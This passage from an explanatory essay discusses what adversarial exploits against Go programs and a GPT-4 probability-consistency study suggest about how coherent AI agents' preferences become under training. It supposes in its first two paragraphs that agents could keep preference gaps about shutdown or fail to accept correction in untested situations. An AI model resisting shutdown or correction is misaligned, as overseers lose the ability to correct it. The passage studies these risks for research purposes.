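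If these losses come mainly from which situations training sampled, an agent should be coherent in situations that were common in training and where mistakes were heavily penalized, and less so elsewhere. A preferential gap about shutdown could persist if training rarely penalized it. A willingness to accept correction could also fail in situations that training had not covered. Average results would not reveal these failures, so developers would have to test rare situations deliberately, as the genetic algorithm did for Leela.

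If the programs lost mainly because they were frozen and couldn't learn from the attacks, agents that learn while in use should become harder to exploit with experience. Being exploited might also change their preferences, so a test of whether they accept correction could go out of date. If the main limitation is that Go has a single goal, the game results can't be used to predict preferences. Researchers would have to offer agents sequences of choices between several goods and see whether training fills gaps in their preferences or removes cycles.

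In an early test outside games, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model that is now obsolete, for the probabilities of future events and checked whether its answers were consistent. When they instructed it to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of serious contradictions between those two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. The samples were small, so the increases may be chance, and the test used prompting, not training. Still, correcting one kind of inconsistency did not correct the others, as with KataGo's rings.
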